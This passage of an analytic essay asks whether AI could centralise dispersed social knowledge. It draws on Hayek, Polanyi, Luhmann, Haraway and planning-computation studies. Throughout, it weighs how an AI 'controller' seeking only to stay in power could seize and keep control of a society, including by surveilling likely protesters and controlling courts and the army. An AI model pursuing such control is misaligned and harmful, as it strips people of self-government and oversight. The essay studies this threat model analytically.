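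The person who has a fact may not see its importance either. Gogoll gives the example of a software developer who knows that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. She thinks of this as a technical compromise, so she does not think to raise it as a privacy issue. She might not mention it even if asked for everything relevant to privacy. A machine that could read all the company's code would be more likely to find it, because it would not depend on her to recognise what mattered. This difficulty therefore protects people less as a controller becomes able to observe more for itself.

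However, planners cannot directly observe everything on Hayek's 1935 list. He said that they would need to know how much of each good people would buy at every possible combination of prices. A shop's records show only what customers bought at the prices they faced. Planners would still have to predict what customers would buy at other prices, even if more records improved those predictions.

In principle, more data and computing could therefore overcome most of the problem of scattered knowledge. The speed and cost of collecting the facts are practical questions, as is whether managers will report honestly, since they may send false reports if they expect to gain from them.

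### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist keeps her balance by making small corrections to the steering, but she could not state the rule she follows, and learning the physics would not teach her to ride.

The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* (2026) applies Polanyi's idea to the current dispute about AI. The institute, which runs fellowships for people who build AI, gives the example of a bank manager meeting a local business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings. But she could not list these cues, so she cannot report what she knows to her head office, let alone to a planning ministry.

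A machine might not need her report. Given recordings of thousands of such meetings and the borrowers' later repayment records, it could look for patterns that distinguish those who repaid from those who did not. The institute acknowledges that driving was once a standard example of tacit knowledge. Polanyi wrote that schooling in the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill, and cars now drive themselves very well. He may still have been right that theory cannot replace the skill, but it does not follow that a machine cannot learn a skill nobody can explain.

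The institute replies that driving involves seeing things and moving in response, whereas the manager has to interpret another person's intentions. It also argues that somebody must choose what to record. The data may include a transcript of the meeting and the firm's accounts but leave out the handshake, so the machine relies on a human judgement about what matters. This is a fair warning about any particular set of data, but it does not show that any part of the meeting is impossible to record, and the manager's own attention is selective too. The institute concedes that large systems may absorb tacit knowledge without anyone telling them what to look for.

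It then gives a different reason for doubt. The manager has a reputation to lose, and she has to balance the bank's interests against her relationship with the customer and her duties to the town. The institute thinks that living with these conflicts makes her so perceptive. That may be so, but a controller that wants to know only who will repay could compare her forecasts with a machine's on the same borrowers. If the machine did as well, the controller would have no reason to care that it had never worried about its reputation. Whether machines can match people at such judgements has to be tested, because Polanyi's observation does not settle it.

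Copying a skill also doesn't gather what people learn by using it. A bank could put the same trained system in a thousand branches, but each copy would handle only its own branch's customers and would still have to send what it learned to the centre. If it can put that into a message, the only difficulty left is the earlier one, that knowledge is scattered.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

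In his 1968 lecture, Hayek remarked that holding a sporting contest would be absurd if everyone knew in advance who would win. He thought the same of economic competition, which he called a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. Firms find out which products will sell and which methods are cheapest by trying them. Hayek admitted that this makes it hard to prove how well competition works. Nobody has a list of everything there was to discover, so economists cannot measure how much of it competitors found. They can only compare societies that use competition with societies that do not.

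Kirzner called the ability to notice such opportunities alertness. The Cosmos Institute retells his story of a mother who cannot soothe her teething child. A travelling salesman sells her a colourful toy for five dollars, and the child calms down. She sees that the toy is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had not acted on them.

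The story is weak evidence against a planner with a powerful computer. The marbles and the container were already in the kitchen, so a machine that searched through possible uses for household objects might well suggest the toy. It could find more uses than the mother did, because it could try far more combinations.

The institute's example of the Sony Walkman is harder to answer. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched the portable tape player in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a player that could not record. Customers had never used anything like a Walkman, and they came to want one partly because it existed. No one could have collected that desire in 1978, because customers did not have it yet.

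A machine might still have predicted that people would buy the Walkman. Morita had seen people carrying large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars, and a forecaster could have noticed this too. But the machine's prediction, like Morita's, would have been a guess until somebody sold the product. We also can't learn much from one famous success about how often such guesses are right, since people seldom tell stories about products that failed.

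Lange had noticed the same effect but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that the television industry created the demand for television sets, "not the other way round". Nobody can therefore work out from current prices which new industries to build, and he thought that planners should make such long-term investments themselves. He was right that a planner can try things out. Somebody has to act and see what happens to create this kind of knowledge, but that person need not own a private company.

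Competition lets many people try ideas independently. Morita's colleagues would have dropped the Walkman, and he had the authority to overrule them. If he had lost the argument, another firm could still have made something similar. When an idea needs a single planner's approval, one rejection is enough to end it. A wise controller could avoid this by letting many people experiment, including those it believed to be wrong, but it would then be allowing outcomes it had neither chosen nor foreseen.

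Some writers believe that this rules out central planning whatever the technology. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli says that Mises and Hayek never made clear whether planning was impossible in practice or in concept, and tries to show that it is impossible in concept. Martinelli distinguishes agents that can only find ways to reach a given goal from "proactive" agents, which set new goals of their own. On this view, entrepreneurs are proactive and neither AI systems nor public agencies can be, so a planned economy would lack the people who drive a market. But this argument depends on a claim about what AI cannot do, which future systems may disprove, and a planner could also employ entrepreneurs like Morita.

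*The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (Devereaux and Koppl, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the argument that does not depend on the limits of machines. Standard economic models assume that everyone could in principle list all the possible states of the world. Devereaux and Koppl study systems that keep generating possibilities missing from every earlier list, so the people inside them must sometimes replace their theories as well as update their estimates. They show that what an observer inside such a system believes to be true never fully matches what is true.

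If societies are systems of this kind, no controller can have a complete knowledge advantage. But the result applies equally to entrepreneurs and everyone else, and it does not show who will be furthest from the truth. A controller that produced most of a society's inventions itself might often be less surprised than the people it ruled. More data about the present cannot supply knowledge that nobody has created yet. More computing power can produce better guesses, but somebody still has to test them and wait for the results.

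### Inefficient planners and powerful ones

One could object that Hayek showed only that planners waste resources, which governments often do without losing control of their countries. Hayek agreed with much of this in 1935. He wrote that critics had questioned whether planning could achieve its ends, not whether anyone could plan. He saw no reason to expect production to stop, or even to stay below its level before planning began, but he expected it to be lower than a free market would have achieved under similar conditions. Even an impressive project could be wasteful. A country could build the best tractor factory in the world and still lose by it if the tractors cost more than the labour they replaced.

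How much this matters to a controller depends on what the controller wants. In 1945, Hayek described the economic problem as making the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". He assumed a planner who tries to give people what they want by their own standards. Martinelli makes this assumption explicit. Supplying a town of a thousand people with 500 cars of suitable kinds is not enough, because each resident must get the exact car, or whatever else, that he or she would have chosen in a free market. A ruler could stay in power without achieving this for anyone.

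Hayek considered a dictator who ignores what people want and ranks their needs himself. He thought this made the task only slightly easier. The dictator no longer has to discover people's tastes, but bad weather, illness, broken machinery and exhausted mines will still upset his plans. If he wants many different things, he must also know how much of the others he must give up to get each one, which was Mises's original problem.

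But Hayek allowed for a case in which that problem disappears. If one need comes absolutely first, meeting it is only a matter of engineering. His example was a director who produces as much food as possible and thinks about clothing only if something is left over. A controller that cared only about staying in power would be in a similar position, since it would not have to weigh a new railway against more doctors. It would still need a great deal of knowledge of time and place to find its opponents, but much less than it would need to run every factory as well as the market does.

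Such a controller could also leave most factories alone. Hayek advised letting the people who know the circumstances make the decisions, and a ruler can follow that advice for bread and tin while keeping control of the army, the courts and the communications network. It would then benefit from dispersed knowledge without having to gather it, but it would have to tolerate people who pursue their own plans and sometimes invent things that could be used against it. A controller that insisted on total control could not accept this, and Hayek's argument is much stronger against it.

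A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay argues that although planning everything may be impossible, states with better sensors and language models could plan far more than they do now, and could cause significant damage in the process. The institute puts the burden of proof on those who think AI could replace markets, because a society that dismantled its price system could not easily get it back. That is reasonable when deciding whether to abolish markets, but an AI could take control without abolishing them.

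## The argument that every observer of society uses society's own concepts

Hayek argued that planners lack facts, but several sociologists and philosophers have raised a difficulty that would remain even if planners had every fact they wanted. Someone has to sort facts into categories before anyone can count them or act on them, and those categories come from the society the planners are trying to observe. Even a more distant observer would use the same categories.

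Some of these writers deny that neutral categories exist, some deny that anyone can have a full view of society, and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann also denied that there is a place from which to steer it. A controller could manage without neutral categories much more easily than without such a place.

### How a category decides what a count can show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics generally counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have actively looked for a job in the past four weeks. Someone who did even one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the total number of employed and unemployed people.

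Suppose a village has 100 adults. Eighty have jobs, but eight of those work part-time and want full-time work. Five have no job and are looking for one, five want a job but have given up looking, and ten neither work nor want to. The village then has at least three possible unemployment rates:

| Who counts as unemployed | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without a job who are looking for one | 5 of 85 | 5.9% |
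| Also people who have given up looking | 10 of 90 | 11.1% |
| Also part-time workers who want full-time work | 18 of 90 | 20% |

None of these rates is wrong. But under the official definition, if the five people looking for work get discouraged and stop, unemployment falls to zero without anybody finding a job.

A later analyst can regroup the survey answers if the statistical office keeps them all, but no amount of computing power can identify the people who gave up looking for work if only the official totals survive. The questions also limit what the office can learn. A survey about paid work puts a man who cares for his parents all day in the same group as a retired man who plays golf. "Are you looking for work?" has no clear answer on a family farm where everyone shares whatever work there is. The question suits a society in which most people live on wages, and the word "unemployment"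 became common in English only towards the end of the nineteenth century.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give an example of the harm a choice of categories can do. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables. The economy looked stable by those measures while trouble built up in the housing market, which the banks paid little attention to, and the financial crisis of 2008 followed. House prices were public, and the banks could have looked at them more closely, but their measures gave them little reason to.

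### Thought that depends on social position

The sociologist Karl Mannheim turned this observation about categories into a general theory in the 1920s. One of his examples in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929) is the word "freedom" in early nineteenth-century Germany. An old-style conservative used it to mean the right of each estate, such as the nobility, to live by its own privileges, while a liberal used it to mean freedom from those privileges. The two could agree on every fact about a town's guilds and still disagree about whether abolishing them would make the town freer.

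According to E-International Relations' *Karl Mannheim's Sociology of Political Knowledge*, Mannheim saw such disagreements as part of a struggle between groups in modern Western society over who may give the public interpretation of reality. Marxists had already argued that the ideas of the bourgeoisie reflect its social position. Max Horkheimer's critical essay *A New Concept of Ideology* (1930) explains that Mannheim extended this argument to every social group, so Marxists could not claim unrestricted validity for their own ideas either.

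Mannheim did not extend this argument to all knowledge. He remarked that the statement "twice two equals four" gives no clue to who made it, or when or where. Similarly, his argument does not apply to a controller's count of the cars on a bridge, though it does apply to her report that the drivers are "rioting".

He also did not think that every opinion about society is as good as any other. Social Theory Applied's *Knowledge and the question of objectivity* (2019) quotes an early paper in which he wrote that within one historical situation "only one perspective conclusion can be correct". In his view, each way of understanding society offered a partial truth. Similarly, a mountain's outline looks different from the north than from the south, but someone standing to the north can still draw it wrongly.

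Mannheim denied that people have neutral categories for social and political life, but he thought that some people could see more than others. He put his hopes in "socially unattached" intellectuals, who came from many classes and might combine the partial perspectives of each. He later argued for democratic planning, so he evidently did not think that the social roots of thought made it impossible to steer a society.

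An AI trained on the writings of every class and party would be less unattached than it looks, even though it has read far more than the intellectuals to whom Mannheim gave the job of combining perspectives. Anyone who does that job has to decide what to keep when perspectives conflict. The AI's decisions would depend on which people had written things down and on how its developers had trained it.

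### What an observer loses by moving away

Arendt thought that modern science had already moved its viewpoint far from the earth. Copernicus imagined himself standing on the sun and looking at the planets. In *The Human Condition*, Arendt observed that physicists later gave up the sun as a centre too, and now choose whatever point of reference suits their purpose. Arendt's *The Conquest of Space and the Stature of Man* (1963, reprinted in *The New Atlantis* in 2007) argues that this movement has no natural end, because anyone who reached an Archimedean point with respect to the earth would need another beyond it, and then another. The essay concludes that the only true Archimedean point would be the void behind the universe.

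This regress need not be a problem for a controller that wants to move only one society. Arendt's other objection is more serious. She wrote that from far enough away, human activities appear as mere "overt behavior", which scientists can study with the methods they use on rats. From that distance, speech no longer seems to mean anything, and cars look like something people grow, as a snail grows its shell.

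Suppose several hundred people walk slowly down a main street on a weekday morning. A camera can record their number and speed. But whether they will go home quietly in an hour may depend on whether they are at a funeral or on strike. To find out, the controller has to know what the walkers think they are doing. It can listen to them, but then it has to understand words like "strike" and "mourning" as they do, so it still relies on the society's own concepts.

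The controller does not have to keep to one view. Anthropologists learn what a ceremony means to the people taking part and also count who attends it. Arendt's argument shows that a view from outside is incomplete, so it would rule out full knowledge only for a controller that never used any other.

The American biologist and feminist theorist Donna Haraway denied that anyone has a view from outside. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) called the claim to see everything from nowhere "the god trick". She argued that all seeing depends on some body or instrument, which picks out certain things and misses others. A dog walking down a street has little colour vision but learns a great deal from smells. People assembled the colour "snapshots" of the outer planets in *National Geographic* from digital signals sent across space, though the magazine printed them as if readers were seeing the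 planets directly.

Haraway explicitly applied this to machines. Her list of modern instruments of vision includes satellite surveillance and computer graphics linked to artificial intelligence. Even if a machine watched a whole country through millions of cameras, somebody would have designed and placed those cameras.

Haraway thought objectivity was possible, but only from a partial perspective, because people can question an observer who admits where she is looking from. A statistical office that publishes its definition of unemployment, instead of presenting its figure as simply the truth, lets critics argue for a different definition. Haraway also distrusted attempts to add up everyone's partial views into a whole, because moving knowledge from one community to another always takes interpretation.

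Haraway thought that people at the bottom of a society often see it better than those at the top, although she warned against treating their views as innocent or beyond criticism. If she is right, the people who could best tell a controller what it is missing may also have the most reason to keep quiet. But she gives reasons to expect this better view without testing for it, and people at the bottom can't see everything better. A hospital cleaner may know which wards are dangerously short of staff but not what the health ministry spends.

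Her argument works well against a controller that claims to be neutral, but less well against one that claims only to be powerful. A spy satellite can find a column of tanks even though it has a particular orbit and detects only certain wavelengths.

### A society without a top

Luhmann raised the most direct objection to control in his *Theory of Society*, where he argued that nobody can describe society from outside it, because society is made of communication and describing is a form of communication. "What is described performs the description", he wrote, so a theory of society has to include an account of itself. He allowed that a researcher with a limited topic can ignore this for practical purposes. A sociologist studying one factory can treat herself as standing outside it, but this isn't possible for a theorist of the whole of society, or for a ruler, whose orders are also communication.

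Luhmann also thought that modern society has no top or centre from which anyone could direct the rest. He wrote in *Globalization or World Society?* that all traditional societies, from antiquity to early modern times, were organised by rank. A king at the head of such a society could claim to represent the whole of it. Modern societies are instead divided by function into systems such as the economy, law, science and politics. Each system has its own test for events, such as whether somebody pays in the economy, whether an act is legal in law, and whether a statement is true in science.

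On this view a government belongs to just one of these systems. Suppose it orders banks to lend to failing steelworks. The banks treat the order as a risk and charge other customers more to cover it. Judges ask whether the order was lawful, and economists ask whether it saved any jobs. The government can easily disturb all of them, but it cannot decide how each will interpret the disturbance.

This is a claim about history, not a logical proof. Luhmann accepted that societies with a top had existed for thousands of years, so a strong enough controller might create one again by taking over the courts, banks and laboratories. The controller would then have to do the work these institutions had done by their own standards, or go without it. Luhmann gives good reasons to expect serious drawbacks, but he does not show that such a takeover is impossible.

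Luhmann's idea of a blind spot applies to any observer, in any kind of society. Observing something means drawing a distinction, which the observer can't examine while using it. A court divides acts into legal and illegal, but it can't use this division to decide whether the division itself is legal. The Political Theology article *Niklas Luhmann* explains that an outside observer can see the blind spot. A historian can study how courts came to sort acts as they do, but she needs distinctions of her own, which she can't examine while using them.

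Luhmann's result resembles Wolpert's, in which a second device may answer a question that the first cannot, but always has a question of its own that it cannot answer. Unlike Wolpert's, which is a theorem, Luhmann's depends on how he defines observation. It also leaves no fact permanently hidden, because another observer can see what the first one missed. A controller could set one AI system to look for the assumptions in another's categories. It would probably find many of them, but could never be sure that it had found them all.

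### People who read their own description

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens pointed out that social scientists interpret a society that its members have already interpreted, and that the members then learn the social scientists' interpretations and act on them. He called this two-way process the "double hermeneutic", from the Greek word for interpretation.

*The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) uses marriage as one example. People considering marriage in a Western country today know that many marriages end in divorce, and this may affect whether they marry and what they agree about property. Publishing divorce rates can therefore change the behaviour they measure, which does not happen when astronomers publish the orbits of planets.

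Giddens's point is that a description can change people even when nobody has predicted anything, which makes it broader than the observation that some forecasts come true because people believe them. Suppose a government pays a benefit only to people who are actively looking for work. Some who had given up will start sending out applications to qualify, and the number of people "looking for work" will rise even though the number of jobs and the number of people who want one have stayed the same.

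Giddens denies that society stays still while somebody describes it. Such change does not always hurt the controller, which has less need of accurate categories if it can make people fit the ones it has. The people who now send out applications also report regularly to an office, so the state knows where they live and what they have been doing.

### Whether an AI is inside society

An AI controller would be embedded in its society like any other. These theorists raise the further question of where its concepts come from.

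Farrell and colleagues argue that today's large models get their concepts from people. The models learn statistical patterns from huge collections of human writing, pictures and video, and tens of thousands of employees rate their output to improve it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues therefore group large models with markets, bureaucracies and print as technologies for passing on and reorganising what people know.

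All of these technologies lose information, as the price of tin does in Hayek's example. According to the article, a model also loses some of the information in its training data, and it should be most accurate about situations that are common in the data and least accurate about those that are rare or new. A controller that relied on such a model would see its society largely through that society's past descriptions of itself, and might see it least well when people did something for the first time.

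The article also argues that large models are not intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), one of its authors, describes language models as a new form of information retrieval, and *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which he wrote with Farrell, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The 2025 article accepted that an artificial system could in principle perceive a changing world, build new models of it and revise them, but said that all existing systems were very far from this. That judgement is now outdated, since AI agents carry out long tasks on their own and change their approach when something fails.

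An agent that tests its ideas can correct some of what it inherited. This weakens the comparison with a library catalogue, but it doesn't place the agent outside society. People also begin with concepts they learned from others and revise them through experience, and nobody thinks this takes them out of their society.

The opposing view is that a machine may form concepts that no human has. Farrell and colleagues themselves expect large models to find patterns "invisible to any particular human". The chess program AlphaZero is a stronger example because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were missing from human play and showed examples of them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions.

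AlphaZero could play millions of games, and the rules determined who had won each one. A controller has only one society to learn from, and somebody has to decide what counts as success. If the controller aims only to stay in power, it has something closer to a game score, but if it aims for a fair or prosperous society, it needs society's concepts to define that aim.

Such a controller might well find useful groups that have no name. It might use phone records and receipts to pick out people who are likely to join a protest next month, although no sociologist would see what they had in common. The data would still include only what phones and shops happen to record. If the controller relied on police officers to act on its discovery, it would have to give them a list of names or a description they could apply. If machines did the work, it would not have to put the discovery into terms that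 people could use.

So an AI's concepts need not all come from society, and the general claim that every observer uses society's own concepts is too strong. But the AI would still be using some concepts rather than others, and its data would depend on which instruments had collected them.

### Whether the argument refutes itself

Critics have long complained that this kind of argument requires a view of the whole society, which it rules out. A sociologist would seem to need such a view for comparison in order to know that every view of society is partial. And if everyone's thinking depends on social position, then so does the sociologist's, and it is unclear why anyone else should believe her.

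Mannheim answered that he was a "relationist" and not a relativist. Tying a view to a position specifies where it holds, without implying that it is no better than any other. Haraway went further and called relativism a second god trick, because someone who declares all views equally good also claims to look down on all of them from nowhere. Luhmann accepted the circle. He presented his theory as one more description of society made within society, and said that anyone who could not tolerate this would have to do without a theory of society.

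These replies succeed for a modest version of the claim. The sentence "Every English sentence uses words that English speakers supplied" is true even though it is itself in English. Similarly, a sociologist can say without contradiction that all descriptions of society, including hers, use concepts that came from somewhere. She can support this by comparing descriptions two at a time, without seeing the whole.

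A bolder version of the argument is that no observer can understand a society much better than its members do. Supporting it would require a ranking of all possible observers, including machines that nobody has built, which no one can provide. But the bolder version is the one that would worry a controller. The modest version gives some support to the premise that an embedded knower must miss something, but little reason to think that the missing part does or doesn't matter for control.

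A concept's local origin doesn't make it false, either, just as Mannheim's partial truths were still true. Indian mathematicians developed the number zero as we use it, and it works equally well in Peru. Statisticians invented the official category of unemployment, but it is still a fact that a particular woman has no job and applied for three last week. Knowing where a concept came from is a reason to check how far it applies, as with the question about looking for work on a family farm, but it may apply very widely.

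### How far detachment can go

Nagel's account of objectivity is the most favorable to the controller. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he treated objectivity as a matter of degree. One view is more objective than another if it depends less on the viewer's own character and position, or on the kind of creature the viewer is. People reach a more objective view by stepping back from the one they have and forming a new one that includes both the old view and the world. They can do this repeatedly, but Nagel thought they could never finish, because some part of the viewer always remains outside the view.

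Mannheim gave the example of a peasant's son who takes his village's way of thinking for granted while he lives there. After some years in the city, he recognises certain ideas as rural and can compare them with urban ones. He still sees the village from a particular social position, but he understands it in a way that his neighbours at home do not.

A controller could take many more such steps than he did. It could compare the categories of a thousand societies, test which categories predicted best and drop those that failed. It would still have a particular standpoint, but the fact that nobody can escape every standpoint doesn't show how much a controller could learn, or whether it would know enough more than everyone else to rule them.

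Nagel also believed that a more detached view is not always a better one. He had argued in 1974 that someone could know everything about a bat's brain and sonar without knowing what it is like to be a bat. A controller could likewise predict everything its subjects did without knowing what their lives were like for them. This ignorance would matter most to a controller that, like Hayek's planner, wanted to satisfy people by their own standards.

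## The case that AI can centralise what people know

Lange wrote in the 1960s that a computer could solve the planners' equations in under a second, and he thought it would do the job better than a market. A market finds prices by trial and error, and people have to live through the errors, whereas a computer can try out its prices before anybody has bought or sold anything. In a market, if pork is expensive one year, farmers breed more pigs. The price collapses when the pigs are grown, and so many farmers give up that pork becomes expensive again. Lange pointed to swings like these, and to booms and slumps in general, as signs that a market may settle slowly or not at all. Each price change along the way also makes some people richer and others poorer.

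Lange wanted to keep the market. He expected it to confirm the computer's forecasts, and he thought computers would matter most for long-term investment. But he did not answer Hayek's objection about where the data would come from. Later defenders of planning have tried to show that a computer could process a fully detailed description of an economy, and that someone could collect the details.

### A plan for ten million products

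Hayek objected that no single mind could have all the facts about an economy. Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), in *Information and Economics*, reply that no socialist ever expected one to, and that even Stalin's admirers did not claim he drew up the five-year plans himself. Administrators have kept what they needed in written records since ancient Sumer. Almost every firm now has a spreadsheet of what it uses and makes, and could send a copy to a planning office. Airlines already centralise the kind of knowledge that Hayek's shipper used to fill half-empty ships, since a travel agent can look up free seats on flights all over the world. Other knowledge, such as which worker is fastest at which job, can stay in the factory, where managers can use it to meet a target set from above.

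The calculation is long because products are used to make one another. Suppose a ton of steel takes five hours of labour and half a ton of coal, while a ton of coal takes two hours of labour and a tenth of a ton of steel. To find the total labour needed for a ton of each, planners can start with the direct labour, five hours and two. Adding the labour in the inputs gives 6 hours for steel and 2.5 for coal. Repeating this step with the new figures gives 6.25 and 2.6, and the results soon settle at about 6.32 and 2.63. Planners can use the same input figures to work out how much steel and coal the country must produce in total to be left with the amounts it wants. Mises's objection that counting labour hours leaves out scarce materials does not apply to these output totals.

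The Soviet economy had roughly ten million products. On a supercomputer of the mid-1980s, the time needed would have depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Solve all the equations exactly | 1.5 million years |
| Improve a rough answer over 20 rounds | 3 years |
| Do the same, but skip every input that a product does not use | 17 minutes |

The last step saves so much time because a typical product has perhaps a hundred direct inputs, not ten million.

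Cockshott and Cottrell's planners would watch how fast goods sold and adjust production, so they would not need Hayek's list of what people would buy at every price. This is a reasonable answer, but it brings back the real-time trial and error that Lange had hoped computers would replace.

### Why the best plan is harder to find

The seventeen-minute calculation assumes that planners have already chosen which goods they want and one method of making each. It finds a plan that supplies enough of each input, such as coal for making steel, but it does not determine whether the same mines and workers could be put to a more valuable use.

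The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long a computer would take to find the best economic plan. He began with the easy case, linear programming, in which doubling every input doubles the output. With the best methods he knew of, the time grew roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities the planners have to decide. He generously assumed that a computer could plan 12 million products, a figure for the Soviet Union in 1983, in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so planners have to decide on each product separately for each place. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long, which is about a thousand years.

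Planners would save little time by accepting a nearly optimal plan. They could split the economy into parts and plan each one separately, but all the parts would need workers from the same limited supply. Shalizi observed that parts that planned for themselves and ignored one another would look very much like firms in a market.

The estimate of a thousand years depends on the exponent, however. The methods guarantee an exponent of at most 3.5 for any problem of this type, but a particular economy might be easier to solve. If the time grew as n^2.5, the same calculation would take about a year, and if it grew in proportion to n, about 17 minutes. Faster computers would also help, and Shalizi estimated that half a century of steady improvement would cancel his factor of 30 billion.

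Fixed costs are a harder problem. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a pilot and a minimum of fuel however few passengers it carries, and planners cannot schedule a third of a flight. Nobody has a fast general method for solving problems with many of these all-or-nothing choices.

Many claims that a problem is too hard for any computer depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026, so such claims need rechecking. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must choose true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. According to the hypothesis, the time this takes must grow exponentially with n. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than that, though still faster than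 any fixed power of n.

Shalizi's figure of a thousand years came from the known speed of linear programming methods and did not rely on the hypothesis. His argument about fixed costs relies on the common belief that P differs from NP, meaning roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. That question is still open. He added in a footnote that, for such problems, nobody could do drastically better than trying the candidates one after another. The new algorithm shows that this is wrong in principle for 3-SAT, but it does not help planners in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

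### Who decides which plan is best

A computer can compare plans only if somebody has specified how many nappies to give up for one more towel, and likewise for every other product in every place. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who developed linear programming, let planners fix the proportions in advance, say three nappies to each towel, but somebody still has to choose those proportions. Voters cannot debate billions of them, and if they vote on a summary, officials will choose the rest. Shalizi thought a dictator would do no better, because one person has no real preferences about most of what an economy makes.

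An AI would not have this human limit. It could estimate billions of such trade-offs from what people buy, or derive them all from a goal of its own. People would still disagree about what the economy is for, but their disagreement matters less to a controller that wants only to stay in power.

Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, also expect computers to make planning more a matter of politics than of calculation. They still see a problem with the data, because every large set of records contains errors and a planner's decisions produce the records for the next plan. If a mill reports the wrong amount of steel, the planner may send it too few lorries and too much coal, and the mistake can spread to every industry that uses lorries or coal.

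### Two cafés and a headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turn from national planning to the question of who should own a business's assets once AI can move knowledge around. In their model, a headquarters can own two cafés or leave ownership of each to its local manager. The two managers cannot do business together without the headquarters. Once ownership is settled, the headquarters and both managers put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbours like to eat. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party what it adds to the business, averaged over all the orders in which the three could have joined.

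The result depends on two numbers:

- λ (lambda) measures the gain from coordination. It is the number of times more a manager's extra effort yields when she and the headquarters have both cafés to work with instead of only hers.
- α (alpha) measures her autonomy. It is the share of that single-café yield she could get with her café but without the headquarters.

Suppose an extra week of a manager's effort yields $60 when she and the headquarters have only her café, and that α is 0.2, so she could get $12 from it without them. The three parties can join in six different orders. In two of them she joins last, and her effort then earns her the same whoever owns the cafés. The other four make the difference:

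| When she joins | Headquarters owns both cafés | She owns her café |
|---|---|---|
| After headquarters, before the other manager (1 order in 6) | $60λ ÷ 6 = $10λ | $60 ÷ 6 = $10 |
| Before headquarters (3 orders in 6) | $0, because she has no café | $12 ÷ 2 = $6 |
| Total | $10λ | $16 |

The manager has more reason to make the effort under central ownership if λ is greater than 1.6. For other values of α, the condition is λ > 1 + 3α. The headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership must produce more whenever the condition holds. It can also produce more when the condition fails, if the headquarters' own effort matters enough. If the manager can do nothing alone, α is 0 and any gain from coordination is enough. If she can do just as well alone, α is 1 and coordination has to make her effort more than four times as productive.

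The example so far assumes that whoever owns a café can run it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig bring in Hayek's objection by assuming instead that a café is useless without knowledge of its neighbourhood. They call knowledge *alienable* if its holder can transfer it to another owner, and *inalienable* if she can't. If the managers' knowledge is inalienable, a headquarters that owns both cafés still can't use the second one until the second manager joins. The coordination gain disappears from the first row of the table, so the manager gets $10 under central ownership and $16 under local ownership. The headquarters has the same incentive either way, so local ownership is better in this case, however large λ is. A manager who owns her café works harder at learning local tastes because she could still profit from that knowledge if she fell out with the headquarters.

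If AI can copy what the manager knows, the headquarters can own the knowledge along with the ovens, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Central ownership then no longer has to lose, though it still may if managers can do well alone or gain little from coordination.

The headquarters might also own more knowledge than it can use. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N similar cafés, where the headquarters can process knowledge from only K at a time. The condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With a hundred cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed about 4.8 if the headquarters can process knowledge from 25 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can process knowledge from all of them. They expect K to rise as AI models take in longer documents and search larger sets of records.

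### Which knowledge AI can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three routes by which AI makes local knowledge transferable. It can use what people have already written down, such as scanned archives and company records. It can learn skills that nobody wrote down, from recordings of people at work or from the data that fleets of self-driving cars send back. And it can find patterns that no person knew about, as it has in card fraud and protein folding. Once, only a local shopkeeper knew that a customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its sales records.

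Records and copied skills help a controller obtain knowledge that is scattered or tacit. The patterns AI finds go beyond anything Hayek expected of statisticians, but they come from existing data, so they do not supply the knowledge that, according to Hayek, arises only when people act and compete.

Other forces work against centralisation. People are still better at some manual work and at reading faces, and they can cope with rare cases on which machines have little data, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these advantages to shrink. Distance will still matter, since a rover on Mars cannot wait minutes for instructions from Earth. Neither people nor machines can write a contract that covers every eventuality, so separate AIs may need the right to decide for themselves when something unforeseen happens. Competition and privacy laws may prevent a headquarters from pooling data, and people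 may want a human judge or therapist even if a machine would do as well.

Some of these forces would disperse decisions without dispersing control. A central AI could send a copy of itself to Mars to make decisions on the spot, and the copy would presumably pursue the same aims. A company has never been able to delegate in this way, because a café manager is a separate person who may have different aims.

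### Evidence from firms that centralised

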